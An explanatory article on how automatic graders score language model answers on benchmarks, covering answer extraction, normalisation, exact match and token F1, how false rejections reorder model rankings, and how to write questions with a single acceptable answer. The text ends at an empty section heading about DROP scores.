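# Fair automatic grading of language model answers: listing every acceptable answer form before scoring

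## How an automatic grader turns a response into a score

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers and outside testers measure what a model knows, or how well it reasons, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each stored with its answer. A program usually marks the responses, because having experts mark them by hand is slow and expensive when a benchmark has thousands of questions and is used to test dozens of models. This program is called the grader (or the verifier, in papers on training models), and the stored answer is called the reference answer.

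People and models can write the same answer in many ways. For example, "0.5" and "1/2" are the same number, but a grader that compares text will treat them as different. If the answer key lists only "1/2", a model that writes "0.5" loses the point even though its arithmetic was correct.

### From response to score

Most graders for short answers find the final answer in the response (extraction), rewrite it in a standard form (normalisation) and then compare it with the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe answer checkers this way in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors. Each comparison gives a verdict, and the score is the average of the verdicts over all questions.

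Suppose a test includes the question "Who wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?" with the reference answer "Samuel Langhorne Clemens", Mark Twain's legal name. The instructions tell the model to end with "ANSWER:" followed by its answer, and the model responds, "The novel draws on the author's boyhood in Hannibal, Missouri. ANSWER: Mark Twain."

The grader first extracts the answer by finding the marker and keeping the rest of the line, which here is "Mark Twain." with its full stop. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a built-in function for this, described in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. The function returns "incorrect" if the marker is missing, whatever else the response contains. The choice of extraction rule can matter more than the choice of model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used three rules to score the same responses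 from one model to the 1,319 grade-school word problems of the GSM8K test. Taking the last number in the response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

Normalisation then turns "Mark Twain." into "mark twain" and the reference into "samuel langhorne clemens". The two strings differ, so the grader returns the verdict "wrong", worth 0, even though the response is correct and every step worked as its programmer intended.

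Averaging the scores requires deciding which questions count in the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats failures of the model differently from failures of the grader. An answer in the wrong format counts as 0 and stays in the denominator, while a question on which the grader crashed or produced no readable verdict is excluded. In its worked example, a run with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash and one unreadable verdict has a reported accuracy of 0.5, or one out of two. A correct answer that the extraction rule cannot read therefore scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

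### The acceptable set

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put the grader's task in set notation. Let $A_Q$ be the set of all correct responses to a question $Q$, and let $R$ be the model's response. The grader has to decide whether

$$R \in A_Q.$$

$A_Q$ is the acceptable set. For the Tom Sawyer question, it contains "Samuel Langhorne Clemens", "Mark Twain", "Samuel Clemens", "S. L. Clemens", "Clemens, Samuel Langhorne", and every sentence that names the man and adds nothing false. Nobody can write down the whole set, so before scoring, an evaluator approximates it with an answer key, which can include listed forms, rules, or tolerances for numbers.

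The crudest such stand-in is a plain text comparison with a single reference answer $a$. It tests whether $R = a$, and so replaces the whole set with one of its members. This gives the same result as testing membership in the set when the set has just one member, and Chandak and colleagues think string matching suits that case. A correct answer in mathematics can have infinitely many equivalent expressions, but we can recognise many of them using the rules of algebra. Ordinary language has no comparable rules for paraphrase, so it is hard to list the whole set or test whether a response belongs to it.

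The subscript $Q$ matters too, because the same string can be right for one question and wrong for another. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about which types of teachers are retiring most. The reference answer is "secondary school teachers", and "secondary school" is also acceptable, but only because the question already mentions teachers. Similarly, "Mark Twain" no longer belongs in the acceptable set if the question asks for the author's legal name.

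### Exact match and token F1

The problem is older than today's language models. Ellen Voorhees and Dawn Tice, who worked on large evaluations of question-answering systems around 2000, proposed string patterns as an approximation. In a passage that Bulian and colleagues quote, they warned that it is "quite difficult to determine automatically" whether a difference between two strings affects correctness.

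The form of text comparison now in common use goes back to SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). SQuAD contains 107,785 questions about Wikipedia passages and required every answer to be a stretch of words copied from the passage, partly because this made grading easier. A system that must copy from a given paragraph has few ways to phrase a right answer, and each test question had at least three human answers to catch some of the remaining variation.

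They scored systems with two measures. One was exact match, the share of predictions that equal any one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. The official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, changes the text to lower case, then deletes punctuation, then deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and finally collapses extra spaces. "The Mark Twain!" and "mark twain" thus become identical.

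These operations can also make different answers identical. Deleting punctuation turns "1.5" into "15" and "-5" into "5", and deleting articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". This rarely does harm when the answers are spans copied from an encyclopedia, but it is a bug when an evaluator reuses the function for a science or mathematics test.

Others have borrowed this normalisation function. The official script for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, has one with the same name and description, as the copy on Code Climate shows. NVIDIA's documentation for its current evaluation software describes an exact-match function that ignores case, punctuation, white space and articles. Inspect also offers exact match.

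Exact match was strict even in the setting it was designed for. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second human answer to each question as a prediction and graded it against the other human answers, and people scored 77.0% on exact match. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and few from real disagreement.

SQuAD's other measure, token F1, in which the paper states its headline results, softens this by giving credit for shared words. The script normalises both texts, splits them into words and counts the words they have in common. Precision $P$ is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer, recall $R$ is the number of shared words divided by the number in the reference, and

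$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If a question has several references, the script keeps the highest score, then averages over questions. Some possible answers to the Tom Sawyer question score as follows against the single reference "Samuel Langhorne Clemens".

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Langhorne Clemens | yes | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
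| Clemens, Samuel Langhorne | yes | 0 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Samuel Clemens | yes | 0 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Samuel Langhorne Smith | no | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| The author was Samuel Clemens | yes | 0 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 |
| Mark Twain | yes | 0 | 0/2 | 0/3 | 0.00 |

F1 gives the reversed name full credit and the short name most of it. But the answer with the invented Mr Smith scores two thirds of a point, more than a correct sentence, while "Mark Twain", the name on the book's cover, scores 0. No cut-off fixes this ranking, because one low enough to accept "Mark Twain" would accept any string. An alias list that adds "Mark Twain" to the key as a second reference would fix this particular case, since the script keeps the best match.

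Real data contain the same pattern. Bulian and colleagues cite a SQuAD question about the believed relationship between two classes of computational problems, where the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" gets an F1 of 0.84. On another question the reference is "50–140 cm", and "0.5–1.4 m", the same length in metres, gets 0. They also argue that an answer scoring 0.6 is not necessarily twice as correct as one scoring 0.3. Human raters judged a sizeable share of the answers in every F1 band above zero to be equivalent to the reference.

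### The two kinds of error

A false rejection is a correct answer marked wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer marked right. The false rejection rate $r$ is the share of correct answers that the grader marks wrong; the false acceptance rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it marks right. If a model truly answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly, and the two rates are the same for all its answers of each sort, its expected score is

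$$(1 - r)\,a + f\,(1 - a).$$

Gupta and Joshi give an equivalent formula. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the grader rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, the model scores 69%.

Studies of graders often report precision and recall instead. These are the same ratios as in token F1, but computed over whole responses rather than words. A grader's precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Its recall is the share of correct responses that it accepts, which is $1 - r$. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both for three widely used rule-based graders of mathematics. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86%, so the graders marked about one in seven correct responses as wrong.

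A grader's precision depends on how often the model being graded is right, so high precision on one model does not guarantee high precision on another. If a model is right 80% of the time, the grader with $r$ = 14% and $f$ = 1% accepts 688 correct and 2 wrong responses out of 1,000, a precision of 99.7%. If a model is right only 10% of the time, the same grader accepts 86 correct and 9 wrong responses out of 1,000, and its precision falls to about 91%. The two error rates are more likely to stay the same from one model to another, provided the models write in similar ways.

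Strict grading accepts only answers close to those listed in the key and tends towards false rejection. Lenient grading accepts looser agreement and tends towards false acceptance. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives mathematical examples of both. The rule-based library Math-Verify wrongly rejected some answers made of separate ranges or several valid tuples. OpenAI's model o3, used as a matcher (a language model that sees the reference and decides whether the response agrees with it), gave credit for sets that were only partly correct.

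Some errors start in the key, and an incomplete key needs a different repair from a wrong one. The key "Samuel Langhorne Clemens" is incomplete because it lists one acceptable answer and omits others, so the evaluator has to add them. If the key were "Charles Dickens", the evaluator would have to remove that entry, because adding "Mark Twain" would still leave the grader accepting Dickens. Under exact match, the incomplete key causes only false rejections (leaving aside accidents of normalisation), while the wrong key also causes the grader to accept a wrong answer.

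Both faults occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad training labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Gupta and Joshi also cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, were wrong.

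### What fairness means here

A grader is fair if equally correct answers get the same verdict, whatever their form and whichever model wrote them.

Fair grading requires using the same grader for every model, but that is not enough. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to apply the same scoring criteria and graders to all models, so that they compare the models' outputs rather than differences in grading. However, an exact-match grader whose only accepted answer is "Samuel Langhorne Clemens" applies the same rule to every model and still favours models that write legal names, because it marks "Mark Twain" wrong.

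The effect of grading errors on a ranking depends on whether they follow the form of the answer. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, among right answers and among wrong answers, it is equally likely for every question and response. They call it systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format. Random errors that occur at the same rates for every model bring the scores closer together but, on average, don't change their order as long as $r + f$ is below 1. Systematic errors can reorder the models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly and the grader never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects 2% of the correct answers from the model that writes like the key and 20% from the other, the scores are 78.4% and 64.0%.

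The part of the definition that concerns form is easy to check. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a reference answer by a rule that cannot change its meaning. If a grader rejects the rewritten answer, the rejection must be wrong, so no human needs to label anything. Similarly, if a rule does change the meaning, a grader that accepts the rewritten answer has made a false acceptance.

When a benchmark measures whether models follow formatting instructions, an answer in the wrong format is wrong, and Verma makes an exception for this case. The evaluator must then state the required format clearly in the question.

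## What correct answers lose under a single reference, and which models lose most

A score does not show how many correct answers the grader rejected. To find out, someone has to reread the answers marked wrong. Two projects did this on a large scale in the early 2020s for systems that gave short answers, and later studies did it for language models. The losses are often large, and they vary enough between models to change leaderboard rankings.

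### Human ratings of rejected answers

The EfficientQA competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference asked teams to build compact systems that answer questions people had typed into Google. Each question had up to five reference answers, and the automatic grader accepted a prediction if it exactly matched any of them after light normalisation. The organisers expected these references to miss many correct answers, so they also had three people rate each prediction (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*). Each rater first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and noted whether it was ambiguous. The rater then labelled the answer definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect. Two of the three raters had to agree on a label.

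Of the predictions that matched no reference, the raters judged 13% definitely correct and 17% possibly correct. The 13% figure is more reliable, because pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct but only 76.7% of the time on whether it was possibly correct.

Min and colleagues then looked at 50 questions on which the raters had called a non-matching answer definitely correct. In 60% of them, the answer meant the same as the reference, such as "around 930 BCE" for "about 930 BCE". In 20%, the question referred ambiguously to a person or event, and in 14%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference, for example a year instead of a month and year. The reference was wrong in 2%. A longer list of accepted forms would let a grader accept most answers in the first group, but it would help less with the ambiguous questions because the problem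 there is the question's wording.

Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of answers to SQuAD questions. Raters saw the question, the Wikipedia passage, the reference and the system's answer, and decided whether the system's answer could replace the reference without leaving out important information or adding anything misleading. They judged 55% of the non-matching pairs equivalent, and two raters who saw the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

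The figure is 55% here and 13% in EfficientQA because the systems were not equally good, though the graders were about equally strict. A SQuAD system is given the right paragraph and usually finds the right spot, so when its answer fails to match, it has often just copied a word too many or too few. An EfficientQA system had to find the fact first and often got it wrong. The table shows both effects. Its last two columns are calculated from the two scores, assuming every exact match was correct.

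| System | Test | Exact match | Human rating | Correct answers rejected | Rejected answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLNLP-FB | EfficientQA | 33.4% | 39.4% | 15% | 9% |
| NAVER RDR | EfficientQA | 32.1% | 42.2% | 24% | 15% |
| MS UnitedQA | EfficientQA | 54.0% | 65.8% | 18% | 26% |
| FB Hybrid | EfficientQA | 53.9% | 67.4% | 20% | 29% |
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 71.6% | 83.3% | 14% | 41% |
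| XLNet | SQuAD | 88.6% | 96.7% | 8% | 71% |
| Luke | SQuAD | 89.8% | 96.8% | 7% | 68% |

The fifth column is the false rejection rate, and it varies between 7% and 24%. The last column varies far more, because it also depends on how many answers were really wrong. About two thirds of Luke's supposed errors on SQuAD were errors of the grader. (The scores of all eight EfficientQA systems imply an average of about 18% in this column, above the published 13%. Perhaps the published figure counts an answer only once when several systems gave it.)

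The SQuAD figures also show that a grader can create a lead. Luke was 1.2 points ahead of XLNet on exact match, but they were 0.1 points apart in the human ratings, a difference within the margin of error.

All these systems had several references to match. Bulian and colleagues used token F1 to score the three SQuAD systems against a single reference and then against all available references, about three per question on average. Scores were 7.5 to 7.7 points lower with the single reference. The loss was almost the same for all three systems, so their ranking did not change. But all three copied their answers from the same passages, which leaves little room for differences in style.

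Language models that compose their own sentences have much more room to word a correct answer differently from the reference. Kamalloo and Dziri (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, graded answers by hand on part of NQ-Open, a benchmark built from the same kind of Google questions as EfficientQA. Hand grading raised the measured accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, by nearly 60% when its prompt contained no examples. With a few examples in its prompt, InstructGPT had the best result of any system on the benchmark under hand grading, while string matching had put it behind older systems.

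*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared string matching with human grading for five systems, including ChatGPT-4 and BingChat. On Natural Questions, the source of the EfficientQA questions, switching to human grading moved one system from last place (50.7%) to third (70.3%) and swapped the top two. On TriviaQA, whose answer keys already include many aliases, the order stayed the same and no system gained more than 5 points.

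### When grading errors reverse a ranking

The score formula given earlier adds the accepted correct answers to the accepted wrong ones. With true accuracy $a$, false rejection rate $r$ and false acceptance rate $f$, it is

$$S = a(1-r) + (1-a)f.$$

Two consequences matter for strong models. If $f$ is zero, then even a perfect model scores only $1-r$. A grader that rejects 15% of correct answers therefore makes a benchmark look unsolved at 85%, however good the models become. The share of rejected answers that were correct also rises with accuracy. It equals

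$$\frac{ra}{ra + (1-f)(1-a)}.$$

With $r$ = 15% and $f$ = 0, the share of answers marked wrong that are actually correct is 6% for a model that is right 30% of the time and 57% for one that is right 90% of the time. An evaluator studying the apparent failures of a very good model may therefore be looking mostly at grading errors.

Now take two models. Model A is right on 80% of the questions, but the grader rejects 15% of its correct answers because it writes them in an unusual form. Model B is right on 72%, and the grader rejects only 2% of its correct answers. If the grader accepts no wrong answers, the scores are

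$$S_A = 0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.68, \qquad S_B = 0.72 \times 0.98 \approx 0.706.$$

Model B scores 2.6 points higher than Model A, although its true accuracy is 8 points lower. If the grader also accepted 5% of each model's wrong answers, B's lead would grow to 3.0 points, because B gives more wrong answers.

For this pair, the order reverses once Model A's false rejection rate passes 11.8%. Neighbours on a leaderboard are usually much closer than 8 points, so a small difference in false rejection rates can reverse their order. If the true accuracies were 80% and 79%, and the weaker model had a 2% false rejection rate, a rate above 3.2% for the stronger model would reverse them.

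In EfficientQA's contest for systems under 500 megabytes, UCLNLP-FB won on exact match by 1.4 points, but NAVER RDR won on the human ratings by 2.8. The difference comes from their false rejection rates in the table, 15% for UCLNLP-FB and 24% for NAVER RDR. Their methods may explain this gap. UCLNLP-FB found a similar question in a stored collection, which included the Natural Questions data, and returned its answer. NAVER RDR copied stretches of text from Wikipedia. A system that returns answers from the same dataset as the answer key will tend to write them the same way.

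If the grader has the same two error rates for both models, subtracting one score from the other gives

$$S_A - S_B = (1-r-f)(a_A - a_B).$$

If the grader rejects the same share $r$ of correct answers and accepts the same share $f$ of wrong answers for every model, the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same, as long as $r + f$ is below 1. (Above 1, the grader would accept wrong answers more often than correct ones.) At $r$ = 15% and $f$ = 5%, a true difference of 8 points becomes 6.4, and on a short test chance is more likely to reverse a smaller gap.

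The equation also predicts that a grader with both kinds of error will overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern on problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Members of the Olympiad's jury graded five AI systems with the rubrics they used for human contestants. The automatic score, which combined exact match with a measure of shared character sequences, ranked the systems in the same order as the jury but overrated weak systems by about 13 points and underrated strong ones.

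This is encouraging, but five systems of very different strength are easy to rank. The scores also differ partly because the jury gave points for explaining the rules of the language, while the automatic score covered only the answers.

### Which language models lose most

The largest public correction of such errors concerned mathematics. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company regraded all 3,751 models ever submitted to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models that it no longer maintains. The mathematics part had 1,324 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Each prompt included five examples of how to answer, and the model had to end its response with "Final answer is", its answer, and the words "I hope it is correct."

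The old grader looked for this sentence, converted the answer into a symbolic expression and compared it with the reference. It lost correct answers at every step:

- **Extraction.** A model that ended with "the sum of the infinite geometric series is" and the correct fraction, 7/9, got nothing because it had used a sentence of its own.
- **Conversion.** The grader could not read intervals, some matrices or a percent sign, and it reduced the equation $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$ to 0.
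- **Comparison.** It treated "k = 1" and "1" as different answers, and also 1/3 and 0.333333.

Hugging Face replaced this grader with Math-Verify, a library that reads more answer formats and checks mathematical equality. On average, models were credited with solving 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. The gains were uneven. The scores of the Qwen models more than doubled, and those of the DeepSeek models almost tripled. The DeepSeek models usually put their final answer in a LaTeX box, a common way to mark a result, and the old grader could not extract it. On the overall leaderboard, which also covers other tasks, the top four models kept their places, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

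Gains also varied by subject, averaging 8.27 points in algebra, probably because algebra answers are often sets or matrices, which the old grader handled badly. So two models with the same writing style can have different false rejection rates if a larger share of one model's correct answers is in algebra.

Hugging Face compared two programs and does not report a human check of the newly accepted answers, so some of the 4.66 points could be false acceptances. Accepting 0.333333 when the reference is 1/3, for example, is a mistake if the question requires an exact value. But false acceptances are unlikely to explain a near tripling, because the old grader could not extract boxed answers at all.

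In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) separated two ways that grading can miss a correct answer. They ran 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks, and prompted each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. In a parsing failure, the extraction rule finds no answer after this marker. In a matching failure, it finds one, but the comparison gives the wrong verdict. They compared answers using exact match for multiple choice, Math-Verify for mathematics, and ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, for questions about a passage.

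The true verdicts came from another language model, which was given the question, the reference and the response. Eleven people checked a sample, making 3,212 annotations in total, and agreed with the model's labels 97.5% of the time. The table gives the change in accuracy caused by rule-based grading, in percentage points, with the parts due to parsing and matching in brackets. The average change in rank among the 36 models follows.

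| Model | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 (−0.5, −23.3), down 17.6 | −25.1 (0.0, −25.1), down 1.1 | −10.3 (−2.6, −7.7), up 2.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 (−0.5, −2.7), up 3.5 | −20.2 (0.0, −20.2), up 7.0 | −12.0 (−5.3, −6.7), up 1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 (−1.1, −0.1), up 1.3 | −18.4 (−0.1, −18.3), up 6.5 | −30.4 (−29.0, −1.4), down 13.3 |
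| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3 (−0.2, +0.5), up 6.2 | −30.8 (0.0, −30.8), down 1.5 | −11.8 (−1.2, −10.6), down 0.1 |

A model's change in rank depends on how much other models lose as well as on its own loss. Gemma-3 4B lost 30.8 points on passages but fell only 1.5 places, because nearly every other model lost a lot too. On multiple choice, its score was almost exactly right, but its rank was still misleading because it rose 6 places as models above it fell.

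Larger models tended to make fewer formatting errors, but some still lost many points. On the MATH benchmark, the extraction rule found no answer in 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's responses, and the model's score fell by 73.1 points. Yet it followed the format almost perfectly on multiple choice. Qwen-3 32B nearly always wrote the marker on multiple choice but lost 23 points in the comparison, while the much smaller Qwen-3 4B lost 3.

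A response can follow the instructions and still fail the comparison if it adds something after the marker. In one example from the paper, Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem correctly and ended with "Final answer:" and a boxed 45. The reference was a plain 45, so the grader marked the response wrong. An evaluator who only counts missing markers would not notice this kind of loss.

The labels differ from human judgments 2.5% of the time, so a change of a point or two may only be label error, but the losses of 20 or 30 points on multiple choice and mathematics are much too big for that. The passage figures also depend on ROUGE-L, which penalises a correct answer for extra words, and the prompt had asked for the exact words of the passage. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose replacing the rules with a small trained classifier.

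These 36 models are all open and many are fairly old, but newer models have the same problem. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) studies how models behave when their input or output is in compressed language, and it counts an answer as wrong if the extractor cannot find it. In 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, the extractor found an answer in fewer than 95% of the uncompressed runs. The worst case was Anthropic's Sonnet on a test of common sense, where the extractor found an answer in 3.7% of responses.

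This made compression seem to improve Sonnet's accuracy on that test by 5 points, when in fact the extractor worked better in the compressed condition. On science and mathematics questions, the extraction rate for the small model Gemma-4-E4B rose by 38.7 points under compression. The paper therefore does not report accuracy gains on those questions where the uncompressed extraction rate was below 95%, which seems a sensible rule for anyone comparing two prompts.

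Specialised models can do even worse. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match, a looser rule that checks only how the answer begins. Prefix match may also accept some wrong answers, so correct answers may not account for the whole 79.7-point gap, but the 0.3% is still useless as a measure of the model's cybersecurity knowledge.

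The models that lose most are those with habits the grader's author did not foresee, such as boxing the answer or adding an explanation. Developers train these habits into models, often for good reasons, and a model may have them on one kind of task but not on another. A false rejection rate measured on one model or subject may therefore not hold for the rest.

### Spelling and dates

Some differences in form come from where a writer learned English. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) searched 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that follow either American or other conventions. American forms made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of those found, depending on the benchmark. If the answer keys also favor American forms, a model that writes "colour" will lose points more often than one that writes "color".

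They then tested how much such a difference lowers scores, without running any models. They took answers that got full marks from the official grader of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, changed only the spelling or the order of the date, and graded them again. Exact match fell from 100% to 33.3%, and token F1 fell from 100% to 77.2%.

All of the F1 loss came from spelling. The six answers with a changed spelling lost 45.7 F1 points on average, while the six with a changed date lost none. F1 ignores word order, so "21 April 2025" fully matches "April 21, 2025", but it counts "colour" and "color" as different words.

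The experiment used only 12 pairs of answers from 11 questions, and only six of those pairs concern spelling. The 95% confidence interval for the spelling loss runs from 23.0 to 72.2 points, so the experiment is poor evidence about the size of the average penalty. It is good evidence that the DROP grader penalises a correct answer in British spelling, which anyone can confirm by reading the grader's rules. It provides no evidence about how many points a real model loses, since that depends on how often the answers contain a word with two spellings.

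The penalty also depends on the grader. Nayeem and Rafiei repeated the test on 33 pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Its grader compares a response with lists of correct and incorrect answers, and accepts it if the closest match is a correct answer. Changing the spelling, date or time format lowered the responses' similarity to the correct answers by 11.1 points out of 100 on one measure of shared words. But the share marked correct on that measure stayed at 97.0%, because nearly all the responses were still closer to the correct answers than to the incorrect ones.

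## Writing the question and reading the answer out of the response

Before writing an answer key, an evaluator can prevent many of these losses by asking a question with fewer acceptable answers. The grader then has to find the answer in the response, and a poor extraction rule can lower a model's score more than a poor comparison with the key.

### Asking for one answer

A question can specify the unit, precision, form, language and number of answers wanted. The table shows increasingly exact versions of a vague question about distance.

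| Question | Some acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| How far is Lyon from Paris? | 392 km, 244 miles, about 465 km by road, two hours by train |
| What is the straight-line distance from Paris to Lyon? | 392 km, 244 miles, 392,000 m |
| What is that distance in kilometres? | 392, 391.5, about 390 |
| What is it in kilometres, to the nearest ten? | 390 |

The last question still allows "390 km" and "three hundred and ninety", but a few rules cover those. The answer's language matters mostly for names. If a question asks for a city's English name, "Vienna" is correct and "Wien" is not.

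*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have only one right answer. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so they had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and usually had to name the season in questions about a television series. A language model flagged drafts that left out a unit or had several answers. A second person then answered each question independently, and the question stayed only if the two answers agreed.

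Some of the finished questions were still ambiguous. A third person answered 1,000 of them, and Wei and colleagues traced 28 of the mismatches to faults in the data. Some questions about the distance between two cities did not specify driving or flying. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition, which had displayed it in both 2014 and 2015.

The reference answer also has to fit the question's wording. While building *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned subset of SimpleQA, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found questions that asked for a month and year but had a reference answer that was either more precise or less precise than that. At one stage they also removed 101 of 1,218 questions (8.3%) because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed, well above the 3% error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Part of the difference may come from selection,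 since Haas and colleagues had preferred questions that leading models got wrong, and good models tend to fail faulty questions.

Mathematics problems often ask for everything that satisfies a condition, and people can write the same answer in many ways. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) rewrote such problems for a benchmark based on mathematical olympiads. One problem asked for all integers $m \ge 2$ with a certain divisibility property, and the answer was all powers of 2 and all odd numbers. The new version asks how many such integers there are from 2 to 2000, and the answer is 1009 (10 powers of 2 and 999 odd numbers). They also added "in degrees" to questions about angles and replaced yes-or-no questions, whose answers a model can guess.

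Rewriting changes what the question tests. A model that finds the right rule but miscounts now gets no credit, and a model with a wrong rule could reach 1009 by luck, though that seems much less likely.

### What restricted answers leave out

Some benchmarks go further and restrict the kind of answer for every question. Each restriction makes grading easier by excluding part of the subject.

In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, states this range in the prompt. Comparing two integers is easy, but the format excludes proofs, and someone must rewrite problems whose answer is a formula or a set before they can be used.

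Other benchmarks accept any object that a program can parse. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the model writes a Python function that returns an exact expression or a discrete construction. The rules forbid infinite series, limits, implicit definitions and numerical approximations, so a correct result in one of those forms fails. Grading still depends partly on a model's judgement, because a language model checks whether the function breaks these rules.

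Luong and colleagues object that limiting a benchmark to numbers and parsable expressions narrows the range of problems. They use a language model as the grader instead, so that "all real numbers except −4" can match the same set written as two intervals.

Each SimpleQA answer must be one short, indisputable fact, which excludes lists, explanations, disputed matters and facts that change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sets similar conditions for its factual questions and also rules out yes-or-no answers. A history test built this way can cover who signed a treaty but not why they signed it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that models that give accurate short answers may not write accurate long ones.

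### Finding the final answer

An extraction rule is usually a list of patterns that the grader tries in order. For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, software from the model developer Liquid AI takes the last boxed answer. If there is no box, it looks for a line containing a phrase such as "ANSWER:" or "the answer is", and if that fails, it takes the last number. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) uses a similar list for GSM8K, and its extractor fails on fewer than 0.1% of responses.

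That low rate is weak evidence that the extractor works. Nearly every response to a word problem contains a number, so a rule that falls back on the last number will nearly always return something. If a response ends "so she has 12 apples left after 3 days", the rule returns 3 instead of 12. Evaluators should count how often each pattern supplies the answer and read some of the responses where the last-number rule supplied it.

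*ABCD* (2026) reports such counts for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. The first pattern, which looks for "answer is", was enough for over 95% of most models' responses but only 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models. If its other patterns fail, the original MMLU-Pro code takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. Those letters include I, so the response "It must be B, I think" counts as option I. *ABCD* uses the wording of the answer instead.

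A language model can also extract the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) sends each question and response to GPT-4o mini, which returns only the letter of the chosen option, and uses pattern matching as a backup. This handles unusual phrasing, but an extractor that sees the question might answer it itself when the response is unclear.

When a response contains several matches, most rules take the last, because models often try an answer and then correct it. Software from Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, prompts the model that extracts answers to take the final boxed expression. The first match is the better choice if the model keeps writing after it has answered, for example by inventing another question.

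A response that offers two different answers needs a separate rule. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored in open play in a World Cup match, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The grading instructions mark "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as incorrect, along with a response that names Weghorst and tentatively adds that van Dijk scored. This seems right, because otherwise a model could raise its score by listing candidates. But a model that withdraws its first answer has given only one, and "1/2, or 0.5" is one answer written in two forms. A rule that grades only the last match can't distinguish these cases, because it accepts a pair of names whenever the correct one comes last.

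Some responses contain no answer that the rule can find. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), extraction of the answer or the model's stated confidence failed for an average of 17% of responses. Some of these responses only implied the answer or gave it in an unexpected format, and others reached the model's length limit before answering. The study dropped them all, which can distort a comparison because each model is then scored on a different selection of questions.

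Checking failures by hand is practical on a small test. A competition may have only 30 problems, so one misread answer can move a score by more than 3 percentage points. Balunović and colleagues review very short responses, parser errors and cases where the correct answer appears in the reasoning but the parser missed it. They also use a language model as a second grader and inspect every response where the two results differ.

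### How a full stop spoiled the DROP scores

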